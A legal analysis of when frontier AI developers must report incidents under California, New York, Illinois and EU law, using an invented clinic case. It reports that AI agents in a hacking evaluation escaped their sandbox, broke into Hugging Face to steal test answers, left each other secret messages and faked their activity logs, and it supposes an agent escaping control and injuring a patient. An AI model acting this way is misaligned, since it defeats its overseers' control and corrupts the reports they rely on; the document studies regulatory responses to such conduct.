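# When a Frontier AI Developer's Duty to Report an Incident Begins

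## What a reporting duty is and when its clock can start

An incident reporting duty requires a company to tell a public authority about a certain kind of harmful event within a set time. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted such a duty for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Those companies know far more about their models than any government does, and they may be reluctant to volunteer bad news. Arnold and Llerena (2026) give this rationale for compulsory reporting in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

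The American laws set short deadlines, between 24 hours and 15 days, so the starting date matters a lot. It is usually later than the date of the harm, because the clock starts when the company discovers the incident, determines that it happened, or learns enough to believe that it did. In a large company, this rarely happens all at once. An engineer may see something strange in a log on a Monday, a support agent may read a complaint the week after, and a lawyer may take another week to decide that the law requires a report.

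### The parts of the duty

A reporting duty has five parts: who must report, which events count, the trigger (the event or state of knowledge that starts the clock), the reporting clock (the time allowed between the trigger and the report), and who receives the report. For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, so the trigger is discovery.

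A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, so a company can pass the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use both these thresholds.

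All frontier developers must report, whatever their revenue, but in California and New York the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

All three states add a second duty with a shorter deadline. When a developer discovers that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or a public safety agency. A developer could owe both reports for the same incident.

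The ordinary report requires little information. The California Legislature required the state's reporting form to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, so it doesn't have to finish its investigation before filing. But whether and why an incident qualifies is a legal question, and someone at the company has to form a view on it before the company can complete the form.

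### Critical safety incidents

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. The definition has four limbs, and an event that meets any one of them is reportable:

- **Weights.** Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their unauthorised modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
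- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic risk" is a defined term. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human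 did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes harm from a combination of programs if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The parts of the "critical safety incident" definition that cover model weights, catastrophe and loss of control all require actual harm. If a thief copies a model's weights but nobody is hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident. Similarly, if an agent (a model that carries out a task by acting on computer systems itself) escapes its developer's control and wrecks another company's servers, that is not a loss-of-control incident unless someone is hurt. The statutes do not define "loss of control", so a company's lawyers must decide both what it means and whether it caused the injury.

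SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, in which the clause on model weights also counts damage to property. This definition only helps to identify which employees the provisions protect and does not expand the duty to report.

Only the deception limb requires no injury, and an incident in July 2026 tested it. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of two models, one unreleased, in a sandbox without internet access. The agents found an unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

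Arnold and Llerena concluded that the breach arguably fell outside the deception limb. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have used every means available to solve the task; public reporting in July did not establish whether they had tried to hide their actions. The breach happened during an evaluation, but one designed to elicit hacking on a set task, not an attack on a real company, so the element about evaluations was arguably met. The hardest element to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, since the breach injured no one and cost little compared with a billion dollars.

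California's officials also decided that no report was due. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, according to Mission Local (2026), a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. In late August, after that testimony, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make the deception element much easier to satisfy than it looked in July. They lend less support to the catastrophic-risk element, so it may well still be true that no report was due.

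The harm requirement also affects when the clock starts, because a company can hardly discover an injury-based incident before it knows of an injury, however alarming its logs are. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce the facts, while these definitions require many of the facts before anyone has to report. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no one is harmed. Under that rule, a company would often learn of a reportable incident earlier, through its engineers, and would depend less on what a victim later wrote in a complaint.

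### Serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act uses a different term and a different test. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out the definition in Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
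- a breach of duties in Union law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious damage to property or to the environment.

The European definition is mostly broader than the American one. It includes indirect causation, serious property damage well below a billion dollars, and breaches of fundamental-rights law that leave no one physically hurt. It is narrower in two respects. It requires *serious* harm to health, while "bodily injury" in the state laws need not be serious. It also has no equivalent to the deception part of the American definition, so a model that tricks its developer's monitors has not caused a serious incident unless one of the four listed outcomes follows.

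Two separate duties in the Act use the term. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. This duty matters most for frontier developers, and reports under it go to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers Article 73 and expressly leaves the Article 55 duty aside. That is awkward for frontier developers, especially because the definition refers to the malfunctioning of an AI *system*, while they must report on a *model*.

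### Which laws are in force

In December 2026, two of these duties apply to frontier developers: California's and the European duty for general-purpose models. The New York and Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who receives the report | Time allowed | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | In force since 1 January 2026 |
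| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | AI Office | No fixed number of days in the Act | In force since 2 August 2025 |
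| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authorities | Generally up to 15 days from becoming aware | Depends on high-risk rules that start in 2027 and 2028 |

SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, who introduced the amending bill in January 2026. The amendment replaced the original text, so descriptions of the act from 2025 may include provisions that never took effect. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

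Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the Illinois law, including incident reporting, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor do not begin until 2028. The firm also noted that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. If a federal reporting standard is adopted, all three states have a mechanism for accepting compliance with it in place of their own rules, provided the federal standard is at least roughly as strict.

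In Europe, the obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. The start date for Article 73 is less settled. The annotated text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*, gives it as 2 August 2026. But a regulation called the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review (2026) reports. The rules for high-risk systems embedded in products follow on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), the leasing industry's European federation. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have few systems to apply to before those dates.

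Outsiders have almost no way to see how developers are counting the days they have to report an incident under California's SB 53, the one American law of this kind already in force. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. At the August hearing, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee called it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state is also still deciding how to sort the incident information it receives. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect this and other open choices to shape California's management of AI risk for years.

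### From the event to the legal conclusion

Six moments lie between a harmful event and the decision to report it, and much of the confusion about deadlines comes from treating them as one.

1. **The event.** The model does something, and harm follows.
2. **The first safety signal.** A safety signal is any information inside the company suggesting that a model may have caused or risked harm. It can be an alert, a log entry, a complaint or an engineer's passing remark.
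3. **Triage.** Someone gives the signal a first review and closes it, watches it or passes it on.
4. **Escalation.** The signal reaches people with authority to declare an incident.
5. **Recognition.** Someone understands what actually happened: this model did this, and it had this result.
6. **The legal conclusion.** Someone decides that what happened meets the statutory definition.

Real incidents are less orderly than the list. Several signals may arrive through different channels, and staff may close one at triage while another sits unread. Recognition can also come well before the legal conclusion, because engineers may know exactly what a model did without knowing that a statute covers it. In a small company, one person might go through the last four moments in an afternoon.

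The gaps can be long. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach traced the behaviour behind it to more than two months before the incident. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and it made its public announcement on 21 July. Little is known outside the company about what happened in between. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to look into whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew and when. Those limits may be tolerable for a safety researcher, but they exclude most of the evidence needed to determine when a reporting duty was triggered.

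### The clinic example

The following invented case is set in March 2027, when all three state laws and the European duty for general-purpose models will be in force. It involves a large frontier developer whose model operates in all four jurisdictions and falls into the European systemic-risk category.

| Date | What happens | Moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | A model acting as an agent escapes its developer's control and disrupts a clinic's systems. A patient suffers an injury. | Event |
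| 3 March | An engineer at the developer sees the unauthorised actions in logs and calls them odd. | First safety signal |
| 5 March | On-call staff close an automated alert about the agent. | Triage |
| 9 March | Customer support receives the clinic's complaint, which mentions the injury. | A further safety signal |
| 12 March | An incident lead connects the log entries, the alert and the complaint. | Escalation and recognition |
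| 16 March | The company's counsel concludes that the incident meets the legal definition. | Legal conclusion |

If counsel is right, the escape was a loss of control that caused the injury, and the injury was also bad enough to count as serious harm to health under the European definition. The developer must then report, and the only open question is the deadline.

Without the injury, the clinic's disruption would look much like the Hugging Face breach, and probably no state law would require a report. On 3 and 5 March, the developer's staff had evidence that the agent had misbehaved, but none of them knew that anyone was hurt. The first to learn of the injury, on 9 March, was a support agent who had never seen the logs. From then until 12 March, the company's staff collectively knew every important fact, but no single person knew them all. Whether the support agent's knowledge counts as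 the developer's depends on imputation, the legal rule that treats a company as knowing what its employees know.

Under a 15-day clock that counts the day after the trigger as day one, the report is due on 24 March if the clock starts when the complaint arrives on 9 March. It is due on 27 March if the clock starts when the incident lead connects the evidence on 12 March, and on 31 March if it starts with counsel's conclusion on 16 March. A report filed on 30 March is six days late, three days late or a day early, depending on which date the law counts from.

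A 72-hour clock leaves much less time. If it starts on 9 March, it ends on 12 March, the day the incident lead first understands what happened and four days before counsel reaches a conclusion. If it starts on 12 March, it ends on 15 March, still a day before counsel's conclusion. The company has time to write the report after counsel concludes that one is required only if the clock starts on 16 March, which makes the deadline 19 March.

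## Discovering an incident: the California rule

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer's reporting deadlines run from discovery. The developer has 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident", and 24 hours after discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The deadlines are in section 22757.13(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack, an online legal database, reproduces.

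### Two separate discoveries

A developer can make these two discoveries on different days, or never make the second. Suppose in the clinic example the incident lead connects the evidence on 12 March, which starts the 15-day clock, and believes the agent has stopped. On 14 March an engineer finds a copy of the agent still running on the system that controls the clinic's infusion pumps. The 24-hour clock starts then, and the ordinary report is still due on 27 March. If the agent really had stopped on 1 March and nobody else was in danger, the 24-hour clock would never start, because an injury that has already happened is not an imminent risk.

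Summaries of the law often merge the two reporting duties. Goodwin, for example, describes a single report to the Office of Emergency Services, due within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk. Under the statute, a developer that learns of the imminent risk ten days after discovering the incident has 24 hours from that point to report it. By Goodwin's description, the report would already be nine days late.

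The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour duty, which leaves some doubt about whether an urgent call to the police replaces the report to the Office. It probably doesn't, because the Office has to review developers' reports and publish an annual summary of them, and it can't do either for an incident reported only to local police. A developer can avoid the question by making both reports.

A loss of control doesn't count under SB 53 until it hurts someone. If engineers learn that an agent has taken over a clinic's infusion pumps but no patient has been harmed yet, the law does not require them to warn anyone, even though a warning would be most useful then. The 24-hour clock can start before any injury only if the incident falls under the deception limb, or under the catastrophe limb because of property damage.

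### No official definition

The statute does not define "discover", though it defines twelve other terms, as shown by the full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) does not define it either on its public page about the reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. That page lists the reports that developers can submit and refers readers to the bill for the rest. The reporting section authorises the Office to make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal standards. If the Office did publish a definition, a court might treat it as persuasive, but probably not as binding.

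The statute also doesn't require the reporting form to ask when the developer discovered the incident, only when the incident occurred. An official who receives a report 40 days after an incident therefore can't tell from the required contents whether it is on time or 25 days late. The Office could add a question about the discovery date, since the statute's list of required contents is only a minimum.

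Some early descriptions of the law counted the reporting deadline from the incident. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gave the deadline in its synopsis as "within 15 days of the incident". *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, also counted from the incident. An earlier analysis by the Assembly committee, written when the bill would have sent reports to the Attorney General, gave 15 days with no starting point.

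The synopsis is weak evidence of what the Legislature meant, because the same document uses "discovering" in its clause-by-clause description of the bill. If the 15 days ran from the incident, the clinic report would be due on 16 March, the day counsel reaches a conclusion, and a developer that first noticed an incident after three weeks would already be in breach. The enacted wording avoids that unfairness but sets no outer limit, so a developer that takes six months to discover an incident has until six months and 15 days after the incident to report it.

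### Three readings of "discovering"

The statute leaves room for at least three readings:

- **The factual reading.** A developer discovers an incident when it knows the facts that make it one: its frontier model got out of control, a person suffered an injury, and the loss of control caused the injury.
- **The legal reading.** The developer must also have concluded that those facts meet the statutory definition.
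- **The warning reading.** It is enough that the developer has information that would lead a reasonable company to investigate.

The argument for the legal reading is that the developer has to discover a "critical safety incident", which is a defined legal category. If discovering something of a certain kind requires knowing that it is of that kind, the clock doesn't start until someone concludes that the event meets the legal definition. The reporting form seems to support this reading, since it requires the reasons the incident qualifies.

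But people don't normally use the word this way. Someone who comes home to a broken window and an empty jewellery box has discovered a burglary, whether or not they know how the penal code defines one. The form gives the legal reading little support either, because the developer doesn't have to give its reasons until it files, up to 15 days after the discovery, and it can use that time to take legal advice. The legal reading would also let the company control the deadline. A developer could postpone it by not asking its lawyers, and if the lawyers got the definition wrong, the reporting period might never begin.

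California's courts rejected a similar argument in a different setting. The time limit on a lawsuit normally runs from the injury, but under the state's "discovery rule" it can run from when the injured person discovers the grounds for the claim. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1988), the plaintiff's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. By 1978 the plaintiff suspected that the drug's makers had wronged her, but she didn't know which company had made the pills. In 1980 the California Supreme Court ruled in another case that DES plaintiffs could sue manufacturers according to their market share, and she sued the following year. The court held that she was too late because the one-year limit had started when she suspected wrongdoing, even though the legal theory she needed did not exist yet.

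This part of *Jolly* applies well to frontier developers. Once people have the facts, they are responsible for finding out what those facts mean legally, and a developer with its own legal department has less excuse for failing to do so than an injured patient.

The factual reading is hard to apply to the deception limb. Unlike whether a patient was injured, whether a model's behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is a judgement that engineers might need weeks of testing to make. A developer could know every action the model took and still not know whether this element was met. In such a case the clock should probably start when the technical staff conclude that it was, without waiting for a lawyer to agree, though the company would still have considerable control over the date.

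### Whether a warning is enough

The argument that a warning starts the reporting period relies on the law's purpose. The Legislature found that timely reports are essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and it directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The state can see the developer's logs only through the developer. If a developer could delay the deadline by ignoring a warning, the least attentive companies would have the most time to report.

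*Jolly* also offers some support here. The court held that a suspicion of wrongdoing is enough to start the time limit, and that a plaintiff who has one must look for the facts. The word "discovery" can cover more than what a person actually knew. California's time limit for fraud claims runs from "discovery" of the facts, and although the statute doesn't mention what the victim should have found, courts have long read it to include facts that a reasonably diligent person would have uncovered.

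Other parts of SB 53 suggest that the reporting clock starts when a developer knows of an incident, rather than when it first receives a warning. The whistleblower provisions protect an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that a developer has broken the law, so the drafters knew how to write a standard that falls short of knowledge, but they did not use it for the reporting clock. The same provisions refer to a colleague with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" a problem, which treats investigating and discovering as different acts. The clause on amended reports covers a developer that "discovers information about a critical safety incident", which fits a warning much better than the wording of the reporting deadline, "discovering the critical safety incident".

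SB 53 also addresses inattentive companies through a separate requirement. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer promises in its framework that staff will review every serious alert within two days and they don't, it has broken the law whether or not the reporting deadline has started to run. This weakens the case for reading "discovering" to cover neglect, at least for large developers. But the requirement doesn't apply to smaller developers, and it doesn't help when a large developer promises very little in its framework.

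*Jolly* also gives the warning reading only limited support. The plaintiff already knew that she was injured and what had probably injured her, so wrongdoing was the only thing left for her to suspect. An engineer who sees strange log entries has evidence of misbehaviour but not of injury. Moreover, time limits on lawsuits exist to protect defendants from stale claims, and the *Jolly* plaintiff had a year to investigate after her suspicions arose, while a developer has 15 days.

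A later case softens this last objection. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), the California Supreme Court held that if a reasonable investigation would not have revealed the grounds for a particular claim right away, the time limit for that claim starts when the investigation would have revealed them. A court could apply the same rule to SB 53 and start the clock on the day a competent investigation would have found the incident. That is fairer than starting it at the first odd log entry, but the court would have to decide what an investigation that never took place would have found, and when, and a penalty would depend on its decision.

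A false alarm does not start the reporting period under any interpretation of the rule, because there is no incident to report. This weakens companies' possible objection that automated monitors produce far too many alerts for each one to start the period. Developers would still have to investigate alerts quickly without knowing which ones mattered, but many people would regard that as a benefit.

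### The data-breach comparison

California's data-breach law, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, is a closer comparison than the rules on lawsuits because it also makes companies report technical events they would often prefer to keep quiet. Since January 2026, it has required a business to tell affected Californians within 30 days of "discovery or notification" of a breach, but it doesn't define "discovery" either.

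California's data-breach law lets a business delay notice while it works out the scope of the breach. The Legislature evidently thinks, then, that a company can discover a breach before it knows everything about it, which counts against making the SB 53 clock wait for a finished investigation and a legal opinion. The data-breach law also covers people whose data is "reasonably believed" to have been taken. SB 53's reporting clause has no such phrase, which counts against the warning reading.

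In the clinic example, the developer first hears of the injury from the clinic. That still seems to count as discovery, even though SB 53 omits the word "notification," which appears in the data-breach law. A developer might argue that the Legislature treats being told about an event as different from discovering it, and left the word out on purpose. But the data-breach law separately requires a contractor holding another company's data to notify that company of a breach, and "notification" most naturally refers to that notice. The word doesn't imply that a company can read a victim's accurate complaint without discovering what it describes.

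The comparison is limited because a data breach mostly depends on whether an outsider obtained certain data, while three of the four types of critical safety incident also require harm and a causal link. A company can often discover a breach from its own logs alone, but it usually can't discover an injury that way.

### The readings applied to the clinic

| Reading | Clock starts | Why | Report due |
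| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning, at its broadest | 3 March | An engineer sees unauthorised actions in the logs | 18 March |
| Warning, as in *Jolly* | 9 March | The complaint reveals the injury and gives reason to suspect the agent | 24 March |
| Factual | 12 March | The incident lead connects the agent to the injury | 27 March |
| Legal | 16 March | Counsel concludes that the definition is met | 31 March |

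Under the approach in *Fox*, the duty to report would begin between 3 and 9 March, depending on how soon a competent investigator would have called the clinic. The 9 March date also assumes that what the support agent knew counts as the developer's knowledge, a question that California's imputation statute governs.

The factual reading fits the statute best, so 27 March is the most likely deadline. The legal reading is the weakest of the three, and relying on it would be risky. The act's purpose supports the warning reading enough that a cautious developer would report by 24 March. Doing so has little downside, since the developer can amend its report later.

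### No incident, no clock

All three readings assume that a critical safety incident has happened. If none has, there is nothing to discover, and the reporting deadline does not start to run, however alarming the evidence. So if the state is right that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, what OpenAI knew in May, June or July does not affect SB 53's deadlines.

The gap exists because lawmakers chose to narrow SB 53 before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of changes that addressed opponents' concerns includes limiting some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor was mistaken to veto an earlier, broader bill.

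The state's statement isn't final, because a court decides whether an event meets the definition and need not defer to the Office's opinion or the company's. The facts can also change. If the clinic's patient had shown no injury until 20 March, the agent's escape on 1 March would have become a critical safety incident only on 20 March, and the developer could not have discovered it before then. Similarly, if later evidence about the agents' secret messages and faked logs brought the Hugging Face breach within the deception limb, then on the factual reading OpenAI's 15 days would start when it learned of that evidence.

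### Penalties and enforcement

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Missing both the 24-hour disclosure and the 15-day report for the same incident would probably count as two violations, but the statute doesn't specify whether each further day of delay adds another.

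For a company with billions in revenue, $1 million is a small sum, and the embarrassment of a public lawsuit may deter it more. SB 53's own penalties don't cover smaller frontier developers, but the law leaves existing remedies in place. The Attorney General might therefore be able to penalize them under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows modest civil penalties for business practices that break other laws. The Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported the accusation that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are, which does not depend on when any reporting clock started.

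### Proposed changes

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" requirement in the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order also convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Their recommendations, released two months later, would "expand safety incident reporting" and give the state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the governor's office (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The proposals listed in the announcement don't include a new reporting deadline or a definition of discovery.

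On 7 December, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced Assembly Bill 1. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the bill, which would cut the 15-day deadline to 24 hours and the 24-hour deadline to one hour, and extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. The bill would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Her office was more cautious than the Office of Emergency Services about the existing law, saying it was "unclear" whether the Hugging Face breach met the threshold. Wiener supports amending SB 53, and the bill can move forward once the Legislature returns in January.

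If Assembly Bill 1 keeps discovery as the trigger, the meaning of that word will matter much more. With 15 days to report, a developer that picks the wrong reading in the clinic example still has several days to notice the mistake. With 24 hours, a reporting period that starts on 9 March ends on 10 March, two days before the incident lead connects the evidence. If a loss of control also becomes reportable without an injury, as covering the summer's incidents would seem to require, the facts a developer has to discover may all be in its own logs. The engineer who called the agent's actions odd on 3 March might then have discovered the incident that day, making the report due on 4 March.

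## Determination and reasonable belief: New York and federal proposals

California's reporting clock starts on "discovering" an incident, while New York's RAISE Act has two triggers. From 1 January 2027, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Both triggers are in the reporting section that the Legislature added to New York's General Business Law.

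A determination is the company's own decision that a reportable incident has occurred. A reasonable belief is what a sensible person would believe from the known facts, whether or not anyone at the company believes it. A company can postpone a determination by putting off a meeting, but it has much less control over what a sensible person would conclude from the facts it has.

The Act's 24-hour duty to report imminent risks still starts when the developer "discovers" the risk. A developer that calls the police within 24 hours must still send the ordinary report within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The ordinary duty is worded differently, and courts usually assume that different words in the same section mean different things. The 24-hour period may therefore require firmer knowledge to start than the 72-hour period, when it should require less.

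### How the wording changed

The reasonable-belief trigger is the older of the two. The New York bill that passed in June 2025 gave a developer 72 hours to report after "learning of the safety incident", or after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. It didn't mention a determination. Its term "safety incident" was also broader. It could include the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

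Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes through a "chapter amendment", a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill after agreeing with legislative leaders on how they will amend it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* notes that she has used the practice often.

Two accounts of the agreement from December 2025 differ on what triggers the duty to report. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) appears to quote the governor's approval memorandum, under which developers must report within 72 hours of "having made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. On this account, reasonable belief alone would not trigger the duty, so a developer that never reached a determination would not have to report. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement from the bill's sponsor published by the New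 York State Senate, describes a duty for developers to report "any time they reasonably believe a safety incident has occurred".

The amending bill of January 2026, which Hochul signed on 27 March, contained both triggers. It kept the reasonable-belief wording from June almost unchanged and replaced "learning of the safety incident" with "a determination".

A court would start from the final text, which the memorandum can't change. The second limb is harder to dismiss as a drafting accident because legislators enacted it after the governor's office had described the duty without it. This is modest evidence, though, since the memorandum may only have been a loose summary of a deal that always included both limbs.

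### What the second limb requires

The reasonable-belief trigger is partly subjective and partly objective. The developer must actually have learned certain facts, but whether those facts are enough depends on what a reasonable person would believe, not on the developer's own opinion.

Suppose the incident lead in the clinic example connects the evidence on 12 March, and the company schedules a meeting for 22 March to decide how to classify the incident. The company makes no determination until the meeting, but the lead already knows on 12 March that the agent escaped, that a patient was injured, and that the escape probably caused the injury. That knowledge supports a reasonable belief, so the 72 hours run from 12 March at the latest, and the report is a week overdue when the meeting starts.

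The reasonable-belief limb also helps with the deception part of the incident definition, which engineers may need weeks to assess. If only a determination started the clock, the team could keep testing and never make one. Under this limb, the clock starts when the results would convince a sensible engineer that an incident has occurred, even if testing continues.

It is unclear how strong the evidence must be. A belief is more than a suspicion, so the odd log entries of 3 March probably aren't enough, but the developer doesn't have to be certain. In criminal law, the US Supreme Court describes probable cause as a reasonable ground for belief and doesn't require the belief to be more likely true than false. A New York court could borrow that standard, though it exists to let the police act, not to penalise a company for being slow.

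Developers can fairly object that a court will judge the facts in hindsight, when a log entry that first looked like noise may look like an obvious warning. A company's best protection is a dated record of what its staff knew and why they closed or escalated each signal.

The limb also has a gap because it covers facts the developer has learned but does not mention facts it should have learned. It therefore addresses a company's delay in deciding but not its delay in investigating, unless a court applies a doctrine such as wilful blindness.

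### Which date controls

When the two triggers fall on different days, a developer could argue that the word "or" lets it report within 72 hours of either one, so a report filed three days after a late determination would be on time. The second trigger would still have some use under this reading, because it would cover developers that never make a determination.

The better reading is that the deadline runs from the earlier trigger. Otherwise, a developer that missed the reasonable-belief deadline by three months could then make a determination and have its report count as on time, which fits badly with the Act's aim of timely reporting.

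The Act also doesn't specify who makes the determination. The second trigger refers to "the frontier developer learning facts", while the first refers only to "a determination". That presumably means a determination by the developer, but it is unclear whether an on-call engineer can make one or only an executive can. A company's internal policy could resolve this by naming a decision-maker, which would affect the first trigger but not the second.

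New York's new office can settle such questions more easily than California's can. The Legislature authorised it to adopt any rules needed to implement the Act, so it could define "determination" or require developers to state when they first learned the key facts. The office must also accept incident reports from the public. If the clinic reported the injury and the office passed the details to the developer, the developer would struggle to deny knowing them.

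### The deadlines in the clinic example

| Trigger | What the date depends on | Report due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | The law combines the support agent's knowledge of the injury with the engineer's knowledge of the logs | 12 March |
| 12 March | One person has to know enough to form the belief, and the incident lead does | 15 March |
| 16 March | Only the company's formal determination counts | 19 March |

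The last date is hard to defend under the RAISE Act, since the incident lead had all the important facts four days before counsel reached a conclusion. The choice between the first two is closer. The clinic's complaint mentions the injury, but the clinic can't tell whether the agent was out of its developer's control or following a customer's instructions. If the complaint were detailed enough to show both the injury and the loss of control, 9 March would be the trigger, and there would be no need to combine what two employees knew.

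The deadline is counted in hours, not working days. 12 March 2027 is a Friday, so if the period starts when the incident lead connects the evidence that day, it includes the weekend and ends on Monday. A company whose lawyers don't work weekends would have almost no time to get legal advice.

### The SEC's answer to slow decisions

Other regulators have tried triggers that depend on a company's own decision. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

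A company could avoid the deadline by never deciding, so the SEC added that it must make its materiality decision "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". The SEC's explanation of the rule gives examples of unreasonable delay, such as putting off a board committee's decision beyond the time it normally takes to gather the members, or rewriting incident procedures to allow more time. A company that follows its normal procedures in good faith generally meets the requirement, even if it hasn't finished investigating.

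So the SEC left the decision with the company and regulated how quickly the company makes it. The RAISE Act sets no such requirement for determinations and relies instead on the reasonable-belief limb. Under an SEC-style rule, the clinic developer would probably comply, because counsel took two working days to decide after the incident lead connected the evidence. The disclosure would be due on 22 March. The comparison applies only to timing, because Item 1.05 covers incidents affecting a company's own information systems, not harm its products do to others.

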